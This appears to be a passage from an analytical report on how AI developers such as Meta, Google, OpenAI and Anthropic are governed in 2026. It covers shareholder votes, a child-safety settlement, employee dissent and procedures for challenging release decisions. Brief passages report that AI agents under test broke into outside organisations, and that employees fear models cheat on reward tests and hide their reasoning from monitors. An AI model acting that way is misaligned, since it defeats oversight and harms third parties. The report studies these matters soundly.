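The vote in May 2026 went differently, on a proposal asking the board to study whether it could link executives' pay to child safety. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 169 million votes for it and 4.78 billion against. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter article, subtracts Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from the votes against, assuming he followed the board's advice.

| Proposal in May 2026 | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg's votes |
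|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection study of chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Study of linking pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

The child-safety proposal would therefore have failed by a wide margin even without Zuckerberg's votes. Investors may have objected more to setting pay by shareholder vote than to reporting, and large funds have supported fewer social proposals of every kind in recent years. Both AI proposals would also have lost. Most other shareholders plainly want an equal vote for every share, which would make Zuckerberg removable, but in 2026 they would not have used it to demand more oversight of AI or children's safety.

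These proposals are also only requests, which a board may ignore. Shareholders have more power when they elect directors. Without Zuckerberg's votes, one director, John Elkann, would have won 44.6% of the vote. He had attended at least 70% of his meetings in 2025, while most of his colleagues attended at least 75%. At a company without a controlling shareholder, that result would put a director under pressure to leave.

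Pay at Meta gives executives priorities other than safety. According to Proxy Impact, the company filed a plan in March 2026 for grants of up to $900 million that pay out in full only if Meta's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031. Zuckerberg receives no such awards, but the executives who report to him do. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak found that companies that paid more in options had more product recalls, so the proposal to study pay was reasonable.

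### The August 2026 settlement

Outside pressure eventually came from the courts. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing products that harmed young people, and awarded $6 million. A much larger case went to trial in Oakland in August. State attorneys general accused Meta of making Facebook and Instagram addictive to children and hiding what it knew. Meta denied the allegations but settled in the trial's second week.

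Accounts of the settlement's size differ. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) gives up to $17 billion over ten years. Deese's *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (2026) and News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) both give $17.1 billion. De Andres and Alacaci's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (2026) reports that Meta itself put the total at about $18 billion. Of this, $12.7 billion would go to the states, and the other $5.3 billion depended on TikTok and YouTube agreeing to similar measures and payments.

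The $12.7 billion is the most useful figure, because Meta would owe it whatever its competitors did. Spread evenly over ten years, it is $1.27 billion a year, or about 1.5% of Meta's 2025 operating profit of $83.3 billion. The required changes to the apps could cost more, since they reduce the time teenagers spend looking at advertisements. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either.

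The settlement also bans cosmetic-surgery filters for minors. Proxy Impact reports an allegation from a lawsuit that Zuckerberg had rejected an internal proposal to ban beauty filters. If it is accurate, the states obtained a restriction that Meta's own staff could not get from him.

The agreement's most promising term for oversight is an independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information and the right to speak to the attorneys general. Boeing's directors never had a source of information like that. But the auditor's work follows from a lawsuit about Facebook and Instagram, and it is unclear how much it would cover Meta's chatbots or its most advanced models. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it.

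### Zuckerberg's case for acting alone

On 12 September, 17 days after the settlement, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. Altman and Musk supported him, but Zuckerberg did not. He replied that every developer has "the responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as it can train its models safely, according to *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (Associated Press, 2026). He argued that companies face liability if their models do harm, and that customers won't use an AI agent that disregards their instructions. He also wants more independent evaluators, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026).

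His best evidence was Meta's own conduct. He wrote that the company had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". This supports both his argument and founder control, because a chief executive who can't be outvoted delayed a product in a competitive market. The evidence would be stronger if Meta had published what the tests found and what it fixed, because companies also delay products that aren't good enough to sell. He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people, not to racing towards AI that improves itself.

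The argument from incentives is fairly good for harms that customers notice, because a business will stop paying for an agent that deletes its files. It is much weaker when the people harmed are not the customers, or when the harm takes years to prove. The states sued Meta in 2023 over conduct that, according to Proxy Impact, Meta had flagged in its own research as early as 2017, and they settled in 2026. Liability is weakest for a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage and there might be no working court to order payment.

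Meta had just made the opposite argument about social media. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said in August that the settlement's success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". Some of Meta's obligations become stricter only if competitors join. For example, the default daily limit for minors would fall from two hours to one. Teenagers who reach a limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta had a fair reason to want common rules. An AI developer that pauses a model faces the same problem when customers can switch to a competitor. The two positions are compatible only if an AI developer loses little business through safety measures. Zuckerberg seems to believe this, but OpenAI's expensive pauses of 2026 are evidence against it.

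### DeepMind's attempt to win independence

Google's AI models come from DeepMind, a London laboratory Google bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis, had worried about one company controlling very powerful AI and had asked for an ethics board as part of the sale. They then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021.

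DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019 and relied on Google for money and computers. Its founders had loyal staff but no legal power, and their only investor was the company they wanted to be independent of. OpenAI's directors did have legal power in 2023, but found that it was of limited use without the support of staff and investors. Google's refusal can also be explained without psychology, since few owners would spend that much on a laboratory and then give up control of what it made.

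Page and Brin's votes gave them control of Alphabet throughout the negotiations, and no other shareholder could have stopped them from giving DeepMind a separate structure. Founder control is meant to make such decisions possible by protecting a company from short-term investors. DeepMind still did not become independent, and neither man's view of the proposal is public.

In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. The people who had wanted to prevent a single company from controlling powerful AI were now building Google's main commercial AI product, the Gemini models.

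### Who decides on a Gemini release

Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, much as OpenAI's framework does. Once a model reaches one, Google may make it generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance function" has judged the safety case adequate. The 2025 text gives examples of bodies that might review Google's response, including a council on advanced AI at DeepMind and a compliance council at Google. OpenAI's framework at least says that the chief executive decides. An outsider reading Google's cannot tell whether Pichai, Hassabis or a committee decided on a particular release, or whether Alphabet's directors would hear about it beforehand.

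The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much discretion this leaves Google. The company opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". About three weeks later it published a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, and critics found little in it about dangerous capabilities. Google had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how it assessed such risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking that promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

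No known harm came from the delay, and the tests may have been thorough. But people could use the model for weeks before they could read what Google had found, and Google could determine when its duty to publish began by choosing how to label the model. Competition is the most likely reason for the delay, because developers were releasing new models every few weeks that spring. The founders' votes and individual personalities do not seem to add anything to that explanation.

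### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body for the whole industry, with the backing of the US government. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. AI companies would fund the body, which would test their models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

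By then the plan had lost its government backing. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they would go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. ETV Bharat's summary of that report, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), says the body would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. It adds that the companies had not decided whether the body would evaluate models itself, and that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead it.

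The missing government role greatly weakens the comparison with FINRA. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. An AI developer could leave the planned body, or never join it, and still sell models. Meta has already rejected the idea. A single developer outside an agreement can release a model that all the members have held back, as the calculation about the unilateralist's curse showed.

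Cohere, a smaller AI company, raised the opposite worry and compared the plan to a cartel, according to The Straits Times. Three market leaders might write rules that they can easily afford to follow but newcomers cannot. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted binding rules instead of voluntary standards, while Altman supported the body. Both objections would be much weaker if the body could publish a bad result about a founding member without that member's consent. It is not yet known whether the body will have that power.

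### What the founders' votes explain

The founders' votes best explain why neither company has to listen to its other shareholders. A proposal at Alphabet's 2026 meeting to give all shares equal votes won about 31% of the total vote but, by one estimate, 96% of the votes not held by insiders. The result at Meta was similar. Both boards had recommended voting against the proposals and had no reason to fear losing.

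Founders' votes explain much less of the difference in conduct. Founders control both companies, yet they differed most clearly over joint standards, which Google proposed and Meta rejected. The leaders' temperaments may be part of the reason, but so may business interests. Google has one of the strongest AI models and would help write the standards, whereas Meta has been trying to catch up and would have to follow rules drafted by the companies ahead of it. The two companies differ less on children's safety than Meta's bad year suggests. The Los Angeles jury also found YouTube negligent, though it put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. Both companies made money from the time young people spent on their products, despite having very different leaders, which points to the business model as a cause.

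Who runs the company probably mattered most in the chatbot case. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can be dismissed by Larry Page and Sergey Brin. A Google employee who thinks Pichai is making a dangerous mistake can at least imagine someone overruling him. This advantage is only theoretical, since there is no public example of Page or Brin stopping a release, and Brin has himself worked on Gemini since 2023, which makes him less likely to stop one.

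A founder's control also lasts much longer than a normal chief executive's. Zuckerberg was 41 when Meta published its 2026 proxy statement, and Page and Brin were in their early fifties. The three could still control their companies in the 2050s, regardless of how good their judgment is or how powerful AI has become by then.

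## Dissent inside the companies and procedures that protect it

Employees can't outvote a founder with supervoting shares, but they can argue, sign petitions, talk to journalists or resign. In 2026 employees of several AI developers did all of these things, and some said publicly that the technology they were building might kill everyone. It is harder to tell whether their objections changed any decisions.

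### The petition of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress. The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, while TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives 1,224.

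The petition is poor evidence of dissent, because many of the signatories' bosses signed it too. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic endorsed the petition on X the same day, so a researcher there risked little by signing. The petition also didn't ask any company to change its plans. TheZvi considers this a strength, since people could sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed yet. But it means the number of signatures doesn't measure how many employees wanted their own company to stop anything.

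The comments that some signatories added are more informative. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, feared that safety work would fall behind and leave ever smaller margins for error. Both described a race they recognized and disliked, which supports competition as an explanation better than groupthink does.

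### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, a little-known researcher got far more attention. Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent about three years at the two companies, only about four months of it at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code.

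Coxon's main claim was that the people building AI, including his colleagues, sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thought many of OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had grasped it but felt bound to compete because someone less careful might get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble".

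Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%, a personal judgment that nobody can check. His admission about the plan matters more, because he helps to run that work and was still employed by the company he was criticising. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

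Coxon's account of how he got publicity is more doubtful. On 9 September the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, and he answered, "Not at all." Two weeks later Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been trying to book him an interview on 9 September. It cited an email and two people who knew of the arrangement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner against superintelligent AI.

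Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation before he posted, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread the post. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, calls this account an evasion. His statement to the Post could be true if the firm joined him the day after he posted, but it still doesn't fit his answer to Baier. Neither he nor the firm replied to Pirate Wires.

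Some of Coxon's critics see his exit as part of a plot to obtain regulation that favours the largest companies. The involvement of a publicist is some evidence of a campaign, but it isn't evidence that his warning was false, and Pirate Wires did not dispute what he said about AI. His finances also don't suggest that he was promoting Anthropic. Pearl (2026) notes in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that he left before his shares there vested, so he would gain nothing if his warnings made the company look more powerful. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which a slowdown could make less valuable.

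Joe Benton also quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. A resignation can alert the public, but the company also loses someone who might have objected to its next decision.

### What employees told Axios in November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their strongest models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The employees worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat on the tests that earn it rewards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring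 them. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that these employees were unnamed and that the report gave no reply from executives to that particular charge. Because the employees were unnamed, readers can't tell how senior they were or how many colleagues agreed. But people who own shares in their employer usually have a financial reason not to spread alarm about it.

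Accounts conflict on how worried leaders are about AI's dangers. Some of Axios's sources believed that executives underestimate the danger, according to Inc. Russia. But Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks, who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and less responsible rivals. Both accounts could be accurate if leaders worry a great deal about AI in general but trust their own company's safeguards more than their staff do, which would be a form of overconfidence.

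There is little evidence that dissent changed a particular decision. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, and OpenAI adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company has publicly credited an employee's objection for these measures. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Axios reports that a source had already told it in August that the Hugging Face breach had begun a broader shift in thinking at AI developers. The breach alone might therefore have led to the same measures.

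The strongest evidence that Coxon's post had influence is that four days later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and promised to admit outside evaluators. But Anthropic had been arguing for a way to slow down since June, so the post may have affected when Amodei spoke and how many people listened more than it affected his views.

### Dissent and the people who decide

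In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly debating whether their work might end in human extinction. Janis expected members of a group to hide their doubts and believe that everyone else agreed, which describes neither company well as a whole.

But Janis's theory is about the small group that makes the decision, and the employees published no account of that group's meetings. Thiokol's engineers argued openly against launching Challenger, but four managers reversed the engineers' recommendation in a private discussion. An AI developer could have hundreds of outspoken researchers and a leadership team in which nobody wants to be the one who delays a model. Its leaders could also argue freely, accept that the danger is real, and go ahead because a rival would. The public record isn't detailed enough to tell these cases apart.

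Speaking freely may be harder for staff than it looks. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, TheZvi notes that the researchers who give interviews about extinction risk are mostly former employees. He attributes this to cultural pressure on current employees and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. Hubinger's reply shows that the pressure at Anthropic has limits, though a senior researcher can probably take a risk that a new one can't.

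### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Companies can appoint a devil's advocate, as Janis recommended, instead of waiting for somebody to object. Before the group settles on a plan, one member attacks it, for example by listing the assumptions most likely to be wrong, and the others must answer the criticism or change the plan. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they heard a devil's advocate's critique than when they heard only an expert's recommendation. Most of the experiments used laboratory tasks, without the pressure from customers or the risk to careers that people can face in a company.

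The weakness of appointing a devil's advocate is that everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned advocates with people who really disagreed. In the three versions of the assigned role, the rest of the group knew that the advocate privately held the view, knew that the advocate didn't, or didn't know either way. Groups with a real dissenter produced more good solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate. Sincerity apparently wasn't enough, because the group could still treat the advocate's objection as part of the procedure.

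A board should therefore prefer to include somebody who really disagrees. OpenAI's appointment of Paul Christiano to its safety committee is closer to that than any role-play, since he openly doubts the industry's safeguards. The drawback is that leaders may find a real dissenter much harder to tolerate than someone the chief executive assigns to dissent for one meeting, because the real dissenter will still disagree at the next one.

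### Premortems and private estimates

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, the leader asks the team to imagine that a plan has gone ahead and failed badly. Each person silently writes down reasons for the failure. Starting with the leader, they take turns reading out one reason at a time until all the reasons are listed. The team then uses the list to improve the plan. Because everyone has been asked to find flaws, pointing one out no longer looks disloyal.

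A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that participants gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they treated it as certain. Placing the event in the past or the future made little difference in itself. People often cite the study as showing that this kind of exercise makes them 30% better at identifying the causes of an outcome, but the researchers counted and classified the reasons without testing whether they were correct.

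Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly in 2010, with students assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. This is useful evidence about overconfidence, although a team can lose confidence in a plan without improving it.

A premortem of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests might have started from the assumption that the agents had escaped and attacked another company. Staff who had seen suspicious activity since late May could have explained how this might happen, but the exercise would have achieved nothing if they had not taken part.

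An even simpler procedure is to have everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks. Suppose five members of a release committee privately put the chance of a serious incident at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. Their average is 9.6%. If the chair, who thinks it is 2%, speaks first and the others each move halfway towards that figure, the average falls to 5.8%. The member who thought 30% now says 16%, and the group is less likely to ask what that person has noticed.

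The best-tested version is the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with ordinary discussion and found that it was more accurate in five, less accurate in one and about equal in two. The method also produces dated forecasts, which a board could use to check whether a leader is overconfident.

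### Reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers

These procedures don't help engineers who weren't invited to the meeting. Those engineers need a way to reach someone with authority and some assurance that they won't lose their jobs for using it.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected certain employees who report dangers. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the company's response, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Companies may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The quarterly rule is particularly valuable because it lets directors learn of problems that employees, rather than management, have raised.

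However, the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, and the law does not protect disclosures made in a post on X. Another California law protects any employee who reports suspected illegal activity, but training a dangerous model is mostly legal. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower", saying that he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

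Formal protections may also fail to persuade employees to speak up if they expect to lose money by doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it. Devin Kim's unresolved lawsuit over his dismissal from xAI could also discourage his former colleagues from speaking up, even if he wins, because they have seen how long the case takes.

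### How safety frameworks score on governance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of what developers promise. It scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

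The twelve frameworks had a median score of 20% on governance, which includes board oversight, audits, people whose job is to challenge decisions, and the company's attitude to risk. A company that copied the best promise any competitor had made on each point would have scored 75%. This gap was the largest in the study, and it should be among the easiest to close, because appointing a risk officer doesn't require new research. Yet most of the frameworks didn't include one. Anthropic scored 75% on this point, and three others scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

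Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies say they "may consider" pausing development but don't make clear who makes the final decision. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may therefore not know whom to convince.

The scores cover written promises, not conduct, and several of those promises have changed. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. The new policy would probably gain points for outside reviews and for the trustees' power to approve some decisions, but lose points for dropping the firm pledge to pause. The study also predates Amodei's and Altman's September promises to admit outside evaluators. A high score does not mean a company's models are safe, since models made by Anthropic, the highest scorer, broke into outside organisations during tests that year.

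### A named owner, a recorded challenge and a tested stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to distinguish procedures that give people real control from those that only appear to. It defines control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and requires that the person have something to lose by failing to act. A company would have to disclose publicly who can refuse and since when, how often challenges have changed a decision, and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop the system.

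| Requirement | How it should work | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision owner | One senior person answers for each important decision | The record has no consequences, so the name is decoration |
| Recorded challenge | Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome objects before the decision | Staff write down the objection afterwards, when it can't change anything |
| Tested power to stop | Someone outside the chief executive's control can halt certain actions, and has done so or rehearsed it | The conditions for stopping never apply, or the company can dismiss the person |

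An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that names anyone who overrode a warning but not those who objected. Any later review would judge whether the owner had disclosed the evidence and answered the objections, not whether the decision turned out well. Otherwise owners would avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of psychological experiments on accountability supports this part of the design. It found that people tend to think more carefully when they expect to justify how they reached a decision and don't know what their audience wants to hear.

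Rosenbacke and colleagues are more skeptical of the promise to put evaluators inside the companies. Bank supervisors, whom Anthropic cites as a model, are not paid at the bank's discretion, and they can move from asking questions to issuing orders and can freeze a product. An evaluator with only access to the company and a right to publish has none of these powers. Supervisors may also fail to use the powers they have. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

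The paper gives fifty historical examples, from football referees to quarantine, but no trial of its recommended procedures together. In one example, the Catholic Church had an official devil's advocate for four centuries to argue against candidates for sainthood. After John Paul II curtailed the office in 1983, the Church named saints much faster. That suggests the advocate had slowed the process, but not that he had prevented mistakes. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies took their advice.

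OpenAI already meets part of the standard. Its framework identifies who decides on releases, and its safety committee has formally requested delays, but the company has not published the objections or the answers to them. Google's framework does not meet even the first requirement, which is to name an owner.

The proposal's most useful feature may be that it covers decisions made long before a release, including which incidents staff treat as minor. One such decision was the advice in June that OpenAI didn't need to stop its cybersecurity test. Under the proposal, someone would have had to sign a form with a space for objections, and might have asked a colleague to look again before signing. Staff would not have learned from the form what the agents were doing.
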